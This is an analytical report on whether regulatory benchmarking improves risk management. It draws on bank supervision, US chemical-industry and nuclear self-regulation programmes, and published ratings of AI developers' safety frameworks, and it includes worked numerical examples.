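The ECB's 85 percent and the Basel Committee's two banks out of 31 measure different things, so they don't show that the ECB succeeded where the Committee failed. The ECB counted banks that had taken at least the first steps in most areas, while the Committee counted only banks that had completed every step. No bank met all of the ECB's expectations in 2021, and most of the Committee's banks had made a reasonable start.

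The tasks also differed. A bank can write a climate policy in months, but may need years to replace the computer systems of dozens of subsidiaries. The ECB began in 2020, when investors and lawmakers were already asking about climate risk, whereas few people outside banking cared how a bank stored its data. Any of these differences, rather than the supervisor's work, could explain the faster progress.

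The finding on accuracy is more secure, because it does not depend on comparing one sector with another. In 2009 and 2022, supervisors and banks judged the same practices at the same banks, and the banks were more positive both times. Supervisors can be wrong too, and they may exaggerate weaknesses to avoid blame if a bank fails. But investors, who had no such motive, also found gaps in banks' disclosures.

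In all three cases, firms changed their governance or policies before their systems or practices. After the crisis, firms changed reporting lines before they invested in new systems. European banks wrote climate policies before they changed their lending, and Australian firms set up board oversight before they built climate risk into their daily work. These cases involved different risks, regulators and years, so a cause specific to one case is unlikely to explain the shared pattern.

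APRA's explanation is that firms assign responsibilities before they develop the tools. This may explain part of the pattern, but the record on risk data suggests it doesn't explain all of it. Almost ten years after the Committee published its principles, banks had appointed people and drawn up plans, but many still underfunded the work.

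## Can benchmarking work before good practice is agreed?

Benchmarking can help before experts agree on good practice, but the benefit depends on whether the regulator claims to know what good practice is. Range-of-practice reports are mostly descriptive, recording what firms do, while maturity models are normative, setting out what firms should do and showing how far each one falls short.

While little is known about good practice, a descriptive benchmark is usually safer than a normative one. It shows firms that others handle the same risk differently and gives everyone common terms for discussing why, but it doesn't establish whether a firm should copy its peers. A normative benchmark gives firms a practice to aim for, which helps more if the regulator is right and does more damage if the regulator is wrong.

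Firms tend to treat common practice as what the regulator expects. Australian firms, for example, were advised not to be outliers in APRA's climate survey. Even a neutral description of common practice can therefore push firms towards it.

### Banks' models of operational risk

The Basel Committee began by describing banks' practices when it studied operational risk, the danger of losing money through fraud, human error, computer failures or lawsuits. Its new rules let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital, or loss-absorbing funding, to hold against this risk. According to Investment Executive's *Basel paper addresses risk management practices*, the Committee's chairman said that the field was new and that little was publicly known about what banks did.

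The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2006) catalogued banks' practices without judging them. Supervisors expected to identify unacceptable practices later, once they clearly agreed on which ones were unacceptable. This order makes sense because people can often agree that a practice is bad before they agree on which one is best.

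The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) updated an earlier paper of the same title, using a voluntary questionnaire that 42 banks completed. The responses revealed differences that a bank could not easily have discovered alone. For instance, auditors reviewed the data on other firms' losses at six of the seven Japanese banks but at only five of the 20 European ones.

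Banks also recorded their own losses differently. Suppose two banks each lose €10 million to fraud and recover €8 million. One might enter €10 million in its model and the other €2 million, so their risk estimates would differ even if their controls were identical. A regulator can standardise definitions like these before anyone knows which model is best.

By 2009 the Basel Committee was making more judgements about banks' practice. It thought practice had matured in many areas but wanted banks to narrow their differences in others, such as how they modelled the chance of several large losses at once. It issued formal guidelines in June 2011, after consulting on a draft of *Operational Risk*. *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) then proposed abolishing banks' own models because they were complex and varied too much for anyone to compare the results. The Committee's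 final reforms, in December 2017, replaced the models with a standard formula.

Ten years of description and guidance had not produced an agreed method. Severe operational losses are rare, so there was little evidence of whose model was right. A bank whose model produced a low capital requirement also had a reason to keep it. The reports may still have helped individual banks improve, though banks also had to improve to get their models approved.

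### The Federal Reserve's report on capital planning

The US Federal Reserve tests each year whether large banks have enough capital to keep lending through a severe recession. It used to assess how well they planned for one in the same exercise. Its *Capital Planning at Large Bank Holding Companies*, published in August 2013, described the practices it had seen at banks and set out what it expected of them.

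The report listed areas where some banks fell short of leading practice. Some had planned for recessions that did not test the weak points of their own business, and others could not show that their plans covered all their risks. A regulator can identify failures like these without knowing the best way to forecast losses.

Banks did improve, and the Federal Reserve (2019) wrote that most of the firms it assessed in 2018 met or nearly met its expectations. But it could also publicly reject a bank's plan and stop the bank from paying its shareholders, and it credits this power with helping to improve planning. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the report alone.

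The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the programme in 2016. Companies it interviewed generally said the programme had improved their risk management. Among the larger firms that gave estimates, the cost ranged from a few million dollars a year to more than $90 million. The Federal Reserve had published no observations of leading practice since 2014, and GAO warned that this limited communication could make it harder for companies to meet the Federal Reserve's expectations.

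### When every firm makes the same mistake

The main danger of benchmarking too early is that firms converge on a method that turns out to be wrong. Before 2008, large banks commonly measured trading risk with value-at-risk models. A bank's one-day value at risk at the 99 percent level is the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100.

A simple way to estimate this is to work out what the bank's current investments would have lost on each of the last 500 trading days and take roughly the fifth-largest loss. If markets were calm over those days, the estimate will be low however carefully the bank calculates it. It also doesn't measure how bad the worst days could be. The fifth-largest loss might be $10 million whether the largest was $12 million or $500 million.

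Markets were unusually calm in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, so many banks' models understated risk at the same time. Those banks would have scored well on a benchmark that rewarded sophisticated value-at-risk models. Regulators had allowed banks to use these models to calculate capital requirements since the late 1990s, so benchmarking was not the main reason banks relied on them. But a benchmark can also lead firms to rely on the same method if it makes that method look standard.

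Shared mistakes are worse for the public than scattered ones. Suppose each of ten banks has a 10 percent chance of using a model that fails in a crisis. On average, one bank's model fails, whether or not the banks all use the same model. If they choose independently, the chance that five or more banks' models fail together is about 1 in 600. If they all use the same model, the chance that it fails for all ten is 1 in 10.

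A regulator can also encourage convergence by revealing its own model. Some banks told GAO that they held extra capital, from about $500 million at one to $15 billion at another, because their results might differ from the Federal Reserve's and they did not know exactly how its models worked. The Federal Reserve (2017) said that when it considered disclosing more, some people warned that banks could reverse-engineer the test. A bank that copied the regulator's model would overlook the same risks as the regulator.

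When firms differ and someone can tell which of them are doing better, descriptive benchmarks expose outliers and help firms learn from each other faster. But if nearly every bank uses value at risk, a survey will make the method look sound, and a bank that distrusts it will look like the outlier.

Comparing firms' practices became more useful once the crisis had begun. By March 2008, firms' results had started to differ, so the Senior Supervisors Group could identify practices that had helped some of them cope. By contrast, supervisors could see for years that firms' operational risk models differed, but they had few large losses to test the models against.

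Regulators can partly make up for this by giving every firm the same difficult test. Before 2008, they could have asked banks how much they would lose if American house prices fell by 30 percent. That might have exposed weak models earlier, though only if someone had thought of the scenario. Regulators can also publish the assumptions behind each method and avoid marking a firm down just for being unusual.

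### When experts disagree about weights

Even if experts agree on which practices to score, they may disagree about how much each matters. Suppose a regulator scores three AI developers out of 100 on how well they test for dangerous capabilities, how strong their safeguards are, and how much outside review they allow.

| | Testing | Safeguards | Outside review | Total if testing counts most | Total if outside review counts most |
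|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 90 | 50 | 20 | 68 | 40 |
| Firm B | 60 | 60 | 70 | 62 | 66 |
| Firm C | 40 | 50 | 65 | 47 | 57 |

In the first total, testing has a weight of 60 percent and the other criteria 20 percent each. In the second, outside review has the 60 percent weight instead. Firm A comes first with one set of weights and last with the other. Emphasising testing is defensible because a developer cannot limit a danger it has not found, but so is emphasising review, because outsiders cannot trust a developer's tests or safeguards if nobody checks them.

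Some conclusions hold for any weights. Firm B always beats Firm C because it scores higher on every criterion:

B's total − C's total = (20 × testing weight) + (10 × safeguards weight) + (5 × review weight)

The weights add up to 1 and none is negative, so B leads by at least five points. A firm's total must also lie between its lowest and highest scores. If the pass mark were 75, B and C would fail with any weights, while A could pass only if testing had enough weight. None of the three firms scores above 60 on safeguards, so all have a lot of room to improve them.

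The regulator can also publish the weight at which a disputed ranking changes. If safeguards keep a weight of 20 percent, A ranks above B only when testing has a weight above 52.5 percent. Readers can then decide whether testing matters that much. But none of these conclusions is reliable if the scores are wrong or the benchmark omits something important.

### A rubric for AI safety frameworks

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose seven criteria, with 21 indicators to help graders apply them.

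| Criterion | What graders ask | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | 3 |
| Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty and for measures that fail? | 4 |
| Feasibility | How hard would it be for the company to keep its commitments? | 3 |
| Compliance | How likely is the company to keep them? | 4 |
| Empowerment | Do the responsible staff have enough resources and independence? | 2 |
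| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | 3 |
| External scrutiny | Do outsiders review the framework and how the company applies it? | 2 |

Graders rate a framework from A to F on each criterion. An A means the framework fully satisfies the criterion and the company's effort clearly matches the stakes. A C means the framework satisfies the core of the criterion but has notable weaknesses, and an F means it fails completely.

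The rubric is normative, but it does not require experts to agree on a list of good practices. To grade a framework's credibility, graders judge whether it would work, not whether it follows current best practice. Alaga and colleagues suggest that the ideal framework might forbid training the most advanced models until someone can formally verify that they are safe. But this leaves graders to settle the disagreement themselves, and a grader who trusts today's tests for dangerous capabilities will probably give the same document a higher grade than one who does not.

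Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, partly because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it earned an A for everything else. If a regulator needs one, they suggest multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, the three categories that contain the seven criteria, with each score first multiplied by a weight. This method penalises a very low score, but the weights would not affect the ranking because they would multiply every company's total by the same amount. The regulator could make one category count for more by raising its score to a higher power.

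They propose three ways to apply the rubric:

- In a survey, independent experts grade each framework and explain their grades. This is relatively cheap, and the spread of grades shows where experts disagree, but people with the right expertise are scarce.
- In a Delphi study, experts grade separately, read anonymous summaries of each other's reasons, discuss them in a workshop and then revise their grades. This can correct misunderstandings, but participants may defer to prominent experts.
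- In an audit, a few experts see confidential documents and interview staff. This is the best way to judge compliance, but it costs more and depends on the company's cooperation.

### Which AI safety practices do experts agree on?

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts whether leading AI developers should adopt each of 50 practices, and 51 replied. On average, 85 percent of respondents agreed with each practice. Agreement reached 98 percent for seven practices, including assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders audit models.

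Support was weakest for telling other developers before releasing a powerful model. It averaged 0.4 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Support was also relatively low for avoiding the release of models much more capable than any existing one (0.6) and for letting developers scrutinise each other (0.7).

These results probably overstate agreement, because the practices were worded abstractly. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that more specific wording would probably have lowered support. Two experts can both favour outside audits but disagree about who should choose the auditor, what the auditor should see, and whether a bad result should stop a release. A regulator has to settle these questions before it can score firms against a benchmark.

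The sample was also small and may have favoured people the researchers knew. About half the respondents worked at AI developers, and they agreed with the practices more than academics did. This may be partly because the researchers took some of the practices from what developers already did or planned to do. The survey took place in spring 2023, before any developer had published a safety framework, so opinions may have changed.

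A regulator could still use surveys like this to decide what to score. It might score developers on whether they commission outside audits, a practice with broad support, but only describe how they share information before a release. It should also ask for evidence that the popular practices work, since value at risk had wide support too.

### Do the graders agree with each other?

Before publishing scores, a regulator can have two people grade the same firms separately. The share of grades on which they agree can be misleading, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

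kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each pass 80 percent of the practices they assess, and they agree on 70 percent. By chance alone, they would both pass a practice 64 percent of the time and both fail it 4 percent of the time, for a total of 68 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement, so these graders agree barely more often than they would by chance.

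A weighted agreement statistic for grades from A to F counts a disagreement between B and C as less serious than one between B and F. This would suit the AI rubric, because Alaga and colleagues expect graders to have most trouble separating the middle grades. In a Delphi study, the regulator should calculate agreement both before and after the workshop, because agreement afterwards may only show that some participants deferred to others.

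The right response to a disagreement between graders depends on its cause. If one grader missed a paragraph, a short discussion will fix the problem. If they disagree about whether a safeguard works, averaging their grades would hide the dispute, so the regulator should publish the range. Graders who closely agree can still be wrong, because people with the same training can make the same mistake.

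### Changing the criteria without losing the trend

A regulator that learns more about a risk has to revise its benchmark, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. The Federal Reserve said in 2013 that its expectations would rise as leading practice advanced, and several banks later told GAO that rising expectations were increasing their costs. Standards can also shift without a formal revision, as when Australian firms' idea of good climate disclosure became more demanding.

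One solution is to keep some questions the same. In 2009 the Basel Committee kept the structure of its 2006 report and concentrated on practices that both reports covered. But the questions that stay the same may become the least important, especially in a field that changes quickly.

Another option is to use both editions for a year, as suggested for banks' risk data. Suppose the same firms average 60 under the old edition and 50 under the new one in the same year, then 55 under the new one a year later. Their scores would appear to have fallen if 60 were compared with 55, but the firms have gained five points on the new scale.

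Regulators can also apply new criteria to old evidence. This is easier for AI safety frameworks than for most kinds of risk management, because earlier versions are often still public. Regrading them would show whether the documents had improved, though not whether the developers' work had.

If a criterion turns out to reward a bad practice, the regulator should remove it from past scores as well as future ones. Otherwise, firms would keep credit for earlier gains that never made anyone safer, and could appear to get worse when they abandoned the practice.

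## Can benchmarking work among competitors?

Benchmarking can work among competitors if each firm would manage risk well once it was sure its rivals would too. Seeing rivals' scores will not change the behaviour of a firm that gains by cutting corners whatever they do. Studies of voluntary programmes in the US chemical industry have reached different conclusions about how much the programmes achieved. The programme with the best reputation is in nuclear power, where firms competed less and a regulator could step in.

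### When would a rival's score change a firm's decision?

Suppose two firms each decide whether to spend money on computer security. In one market, each firm has its own network, and customers buy from the cheaper firm because they cannot see how secure either firm is. In the other market, the firms share a network, so a criminal who breaks into one firm can reach both. The table gives invented annual profits in millions of dollars.

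| What the firms do | Separate networks | Shared network |
|---|---|---|
| Both spend | 10 each | 10 each |
| One spends and the other cuts | Spender 4, cutter 12 | Spender 4, cutter 8 |
| Both cut | 6 each | 6 each |

With separate networks, cutting spending adds $2 million to a firm's profit whatever its rival does. The firm earns $12 million instead of $10 million if the rival spends, and $6 million instead of $4 million if the rival cuts. Both firms therefore cut and earn $6 million each, although each would earn $10 million if both spent. Telling each firm what the other spends doesn't change this, because cutting is more profitable either way.

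With a shared network, each firm does best by matching its rival. If p is the chance that the rival spends, a firm can expect:

profit from spending = 10p + 4(1 − p)

profit from cutting = 8p + 6(1 − p)

A firm does better by spending if p, the chance that its rival spends, is more than one half, so a comparison can change the outcome if the firm believes it. Suppose a firm puts that chance at 40 percent, then learns that its rival has a good score. If inspectors give good scores to 90 percent of firms that spend and 20 percent of firms that cut, the chance rises to 75 percent, and the firm should spend too. But if firms score themselves, and 80 percent of those that cut claim a good score, the chance rises only to 43 percent, and the firm will still cut.

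An accurate comparison can also do harm. A firm that had assumed its rival was spending on risk management may learn that it isn't, and stop its own spending. Some AI developers reserve the right in their safety frameworks to relax safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them.

Even with separate networks, information can help if a regulator acts on it. Any expected penalty above $2 million would make spending the better choice. The fine has to exceed $20 million if the regulator catches one in ten firms that cut spending, but only $4 million if benchmarking helps it catch half of them.

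Firms that compete for many years might also deter each other from cutting spending. Each could threaten to stop its own spending if the other cuts. A firm that cut would then gain $2 million once and lose $4 million in every later year. Benchmarking would help by revealing cuts quickly. But carrying out the threat would leave both firms less secure, and the threat would work poorly in an industry with dozens of firms, because a firm couldn't punish one competitor without punishing the others.

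### Sharing the harm is not enough

An industry is more like the shared network if a weak firm can undo the efforts of careful ones and firms win little business by cutting their spending. It is more like the separate networks if customers choose on price or speed, cannot judge safety, and do not suffer most of the harm.

When an accident at one firm damages all of them, each firm can be tempted to free-ride, or enjoy the benefits of other firms' safety efforts without contributing. Suppose an accident at any of ten firms would cost every firm $100 million in lost trust and tighter rules. By spending $3 million a year, a firm can lower its own chance of an accident by two percentage points. This saves it only $2 million on average, so it will not spend the money, even though the ten firms together would save $20 million.

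Each firm would still like the other nine to spend. Shared harm therefore gives firms a strong reason to put pressure on each other, even when it gives none of them enough reason to act alone. A firm with more at stake may act even if the others don't. In the example, a firm that stood to lose $200 million would save $4 million by spending $3 million. King and Lenox argue in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that chemical companies as large as Du Pont are in this position.

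Trade associations face the same problem with membership. Nash, who compared the environmental codes of US trade associations, points out that firms can enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining. She found that associations imposed codes on their members only in industries that the public and government distrusted.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

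In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to King and Lenox, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

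Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or using less office paper. The association held thousands of meetings a year where leading companies could find and help weaker ones. However, one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a company for falling short.

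King and Lenox tested the programme using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database to which US factories must report their toxic emissions. They studied 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. The programme had 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and they tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than other firms.

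In King and Lenox's main model, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm with its own record before and after joining or leaving, but that test had little statistical power because few firms joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them better.

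Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half. The decline sped up after Responsible Care began, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the programme achieved.

Selection bias could also have distorted the comparison in either direction. Firms may have joined because they found pollution hard to reduce and wanted help, or because they were going to reduce it anyway and wanted the credit. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001.

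Their method relies on the fact that when a company joins the programme, all its plants join. Suppose a company joins because of local pressure over its plant in New Jersey. Its plant in Louisiana then joins too, for reasons that have little to do with pollution in Louisiana, so comparing it with similar plants outside the programme is fairer. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year across all the plants, so the increase would cancel roughly four years of that decline.

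The method assumes that pressure on one plant does not affect pollution at another. Membership would look better than it was if the company applied what it learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, and worse if it moved its dirtiest work there. The size of the effect also depends on the model. In an earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found increases of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution per employee, and only in some of their calculations. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

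The same researchers reached the opposite conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3 percent. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate was only 0.66, which would be a fall of about 15 percent from the same baseline. The larger estimate corrects for selection by using regulatory pressure over pollution to predict which firms would join. This correction fails if firms under such pressure also replaced old, accident-prone equipment.

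If both results are right, companies' different incentives to prevent explosions and routine pollution may explain them. An explosion can destroy the company's own plant, injure its workers and damage the whole industry's reputation, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. There were hints of the same difference between spam and phishing in the Asian security trial. Neither study of Responsible Care tested this explanation.

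### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The programme was named 33/50 after these targets. It was more a pledge than a benchmark, but companies' releases were already public, so anyone could compare them. The EPA invited 10,167 firms and 1,294 joined. It offered them public recognition and technical help, and set no penalty for refusing, dropping out or missing the targets.

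Releases of the 17 chemicals had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule. Between 1990 and 1996 they fell by 59.3 percent at the firms that joined and by 42.9 percent at other firms. However, an international treaty was already phasing out two of the chemicals, and the reductions were counted from 1988, so they included some that firms had made before the programme existed.

Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, corrected for selection by first modelling which firms would join. Using data on 319 manufacturers, they estimated that participation reduced participants' releases by more than 45 percent of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. They note that an earlier estimate was less than 19 percent.

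Innes and Sam also found evidence that firms may have joined to reduce scrutiny from regulators. A firm that had recently faced enforcement action under environmental law was about 12 percentage points more likely to join. By 1995, joining had reduced inspections of a firm's facilities by an estimated 37 percent and the likelihood of enforcement action by an estimated 44 percent. The EPA had said it would not relax enforcement for participants, but federal and state inspectors seem to have treated them more leniently. If firms joined for this leniency, the programme depended on the regulator's legal powers even though it imposed no duties.

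*Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) found no such benefit among 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 companies that had joined. Some of these facilities had made their own commitments to the EPA, but the commitments were not associated with lower releases. However, a company that had pledged to reduce its pollution might have done so at all its facilities, and comparing facilities with and without commitments would miss those reductions.

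Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, included facilities of companies that had not joined, and found that participating facilities reduced their releases significantly faster. The effect looked weaker when they counted every facility of a participating company as a participant. Only 1,033 of those companies' 5,832 facilities had actually taken part, according to a preliminary draft, *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (2008). In the draft, facilities that joined in the first year made the largest reductions, while those that joined later made no clear reduction and may have been free-riding on the programme's good reputation.

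Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) write that some researchers consider voluntary pollution programmes quite effective, while others argue "with equal conviction" that they are ineffective or even counterproductive. Studies comparing participants in the 33/50 programme with non-participants are somewhat more encouraging. But those participants had promised measurable reductions in named chemicals, a more specific target than a risk management score.

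### Grading nuclear plants

The US nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when part of a reactor core melted. INPO evaluates each plant with the help of staff from other utilities and gives it a numerical grade. It shares the grades with the industry's chief executives but not with the public. A chief executive whose plant gets a poor grade therefore has to face peers whose own businesses would be threatened by an accident there.

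An accident at one nuclear plant threatens every utility that owns one, because the public and the government may respond by turning against all of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* credits the industry's support for INPO to its recognition that any one utility's actions affect every other. The law also requires the owners of other large reactors to help pay if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers.

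INPO's grades have financial consequences too. In a presentation, Ellis, a chief executive of INPO, lists insurance rates among the ways INPO holds plants to account, along with follow-up work and pressure from the industry. If a poor grade raises a plant's premium, its owner pays for weak safety before anything goes wrong. In the earlier example, this reduces the profit from cutting.

Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, gives the best-known account of INPO and considers self-regulation a surprising success. Drawing on his work, King and Lenox explain that INPO might have succeeded where Responsible Care did not because there were fewer companies, government regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was what Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which made its own inspections and in one case ordered a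 shutdown.

Rees's study is a history of one industry, so it cannot show how safe the plants would have been without INPO. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators everywhere learned from the accident. Later statistical studies have mostly examined the chemical industry. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain that in concentrated industries almost every firm usually joins such a programme at about the same time, which leaves few outsiders to compare them with.

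INPO is also weak evidence about competitors, because a utility with its own territory and regulated prices had little to lose by helping another. Oil companies would be a harder test, because they compete for drilling rights and customers. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the presidential commission considered recommending a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman said any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

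### What can rivals safely share?

Safety information is often commercially sensitive, although the commission later titled its chapter on reforming the industry *Safety is not proprietary*. A detailed account of a firm's controls can reveal how its product works, what it plans to sell next, or where an attacker could get in. A firm may be willing to share such details with an inspector but not with a rival's chief executive.

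King and Lenox note that competition law often restricts how far members of an industry can penalise each other for breaking a joint agreement. If a trade association expelled a firm for poor safety, the firm could claim that its rivals were using safety as a pretext to push it out of the market. This may be one reason Responsible Care relied on gentle pressure.

Exchanging information can be illegal even if nobody imposes a penalty, because rivals who know each other's prices, output or plans can collude more easily. Data on risk can reveal these things by accident. Suppose two chemical firms secretly agree to make only 100 tonnes each a month to keep prices high, and making each tonne releases one kilogram of a pollutant. If one firm reports releasing 130 kilograms, the other can tell that it has probably broken the agreement, so sharing pollution data would help them enforce the cartel.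 A joint promise to delay a risky product is a more direct problem because it limits supply, as cartels do.

A regulator avoids much of this difficulty by collecting the information itself. Firms share their information with the regulator rather than with each other, confidentiality rules usually limit what it can disclose, and it doesn't compete with them. It can then publish a range-of-practice report that doesn't name firms, as the Basel Committee did for operational risk.

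Anonymity is harder to protect when there are few firms. Suppose three firms score 40, 60 and 80, and the regulator publishes the average of 60 and the range of 40 to 80. The firm that scored 80 can work out that its rivals scored 40 and 60, and may guess which rival got which score. The regulator can reduce this risk by describing practices without publishing scores, or by waiting until the information is out of date. But firms then learn less about whether their rivals are spending on safety today, which they would need to know in the shared-network example.

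### Which conditions made the difference?

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | 33/50 | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What firms had to do | Adopt management practices | Reduce named chemicals | Meet standards for running a plant |
| Who measured it | The firms | The firms, under a legal duty to report releases | Evaluators, including staff from other utilities |
| Consequences | Gentle pressure | Apparently fewer inspections for participants | Pressure from other utilities, insurance costs and possible action by the NRC |
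| Competition | Normal | Normal | Limited by regulation |
| Result | No fall in pollution linked to membership, but probably fewer accidents | Disputed, with some evidence of lower releases | A strong reputation, but no comparison group |

Making performance visible does not seem to be enough to improve it. Responsible Care members reported their emissions to the same public database as the firms in 33/50, but membership did not reduce their pollution. One difference is that the goal of 33/50 was lower emissions, while Responsible Care called for practices that a firm could adopt without polluting less. Another is that inspectors seem to have rewarded firms for joining 33/50.

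King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from informed outsiders, who can investigate a firm and have no commercial interest in the outcome. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* similarly finds that effective programmes have an outside threat, such as government regulation, and clear, impartial evaluation. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, a summary of research on Responsible Care, suggests that most firms may comply voluntarily only if the free-riding minority is forced to comply. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, the chemical industry began to require independent certification under Responsible Care in 2005, after the period that the pollution studies cover.

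Three programmes are too few to show which condition matters most, especially as INPO met nearly all of them. Penalties may not always be necessary, since Responsible Care members seem to have reduced accidents, which were expensive for them, without any. The case for outside penalties is stronger for harms like pollution, where a firm can save money by leaving other people to suffer the damage.

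## Have published ratings changed AI developers' safety frameworks?

Most published ratings of AI developers come from non-profits and academics, who can embarrass a company but cannot inspect it, order it to improve or fine it. Their record is therefore mainly evidence about the effect of publicity, and weaker evidence about what a regulator could achieve.

So far, published ratings do not seem to have stopped developers from weakening the commitments in their safety frameworks. Raters have given developers many specific suggestions, but in the revisions that researchers have traced, developers weakened existing commitments about three times as often as they strengthened them, though they also added many new ones. New laws arrived at the same time, so it is hard to know what the frameworks would look like without the ratings.

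### Scoring twelve frameworks

The most detailed rating is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI published in December 2025. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with a reason, a suggested improvement and, where the framework has relevant text, quotations from it, so a developer can see where it lost points. This is close to the specific feedback that worked best in health care.

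A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice, and 100 percent if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises earn more than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas:

- risk identification, or how the developer finds out what could go wrong;
- risk analysis and evaluation, or how it decides how much risk is acceptable and measures whether a model exceeds that level;
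- risk treatment, or which safeguards it applies;
- risk governance, or who makes the decisions and who checks them.

Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The standard is deliberately demanding because it comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. But eight of the 12 developers scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit, although companies could fill both gaps without any new science.

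These scores cover only published frameworks, so a developer with careful but unpublished practices would score badly. The criteria test whether a framework contains a process, not whether the process is any good, so a developer could earn points for setting a danger threshold that is far too high. Stelling and colleagues also point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that reports a model's test results and limits, although xAI had promised in its framework to share such results.

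Raters can also disagree about who is ahead. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5 percent and 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues counted only the commitments in each company's framework, while AI Lab Watch also counted things like safety research. Both choices are defensible, but a company that does badly in one rating can point to the other.

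### How far could developers improve by copying each other?

The peer ceiling is the score a developer would get if it matched the best framework on every criterion. Stelling and colleagues take the highest score that any of the 12 developers achieved on each criterion, multiply it by the criterion's weight, and add up the results:

peer ceiling = sum of (weight of criterion × highest score on that criterion)

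The table shows the calculation for three of the governance criteria. The scores are real, but the averages give the three criteria equal weight for simplicity.

| Criterion | Anthropic | G42 | NVIDIA | Highest of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Management risk committee | 0% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Central risk function | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 25% | 38% | 17% | 72% |

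No developer comes close to 72 percent, because their strengths are in different areas. A developer that matched the best peer score on each of the 65 criteria would score 54 percent overall, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

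Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap is widest in governance because good practice already exists there. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, but most AI developers haven't adopted them. The gap is narrowest in risk analysis because even the leaders are weak. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to state an acceptable level of risk from an advanced model and measure whether the model stays below it. If this is right, comparison could help with governance now, but risk analysis needs research first.

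AI developers' median score for governance is about as low as their scores for everything else, so most have not documented even the comparatively easy step of setting up oversight. This is surprising because large banks and Australian financial firms tended to take that step before they changed their daily work.

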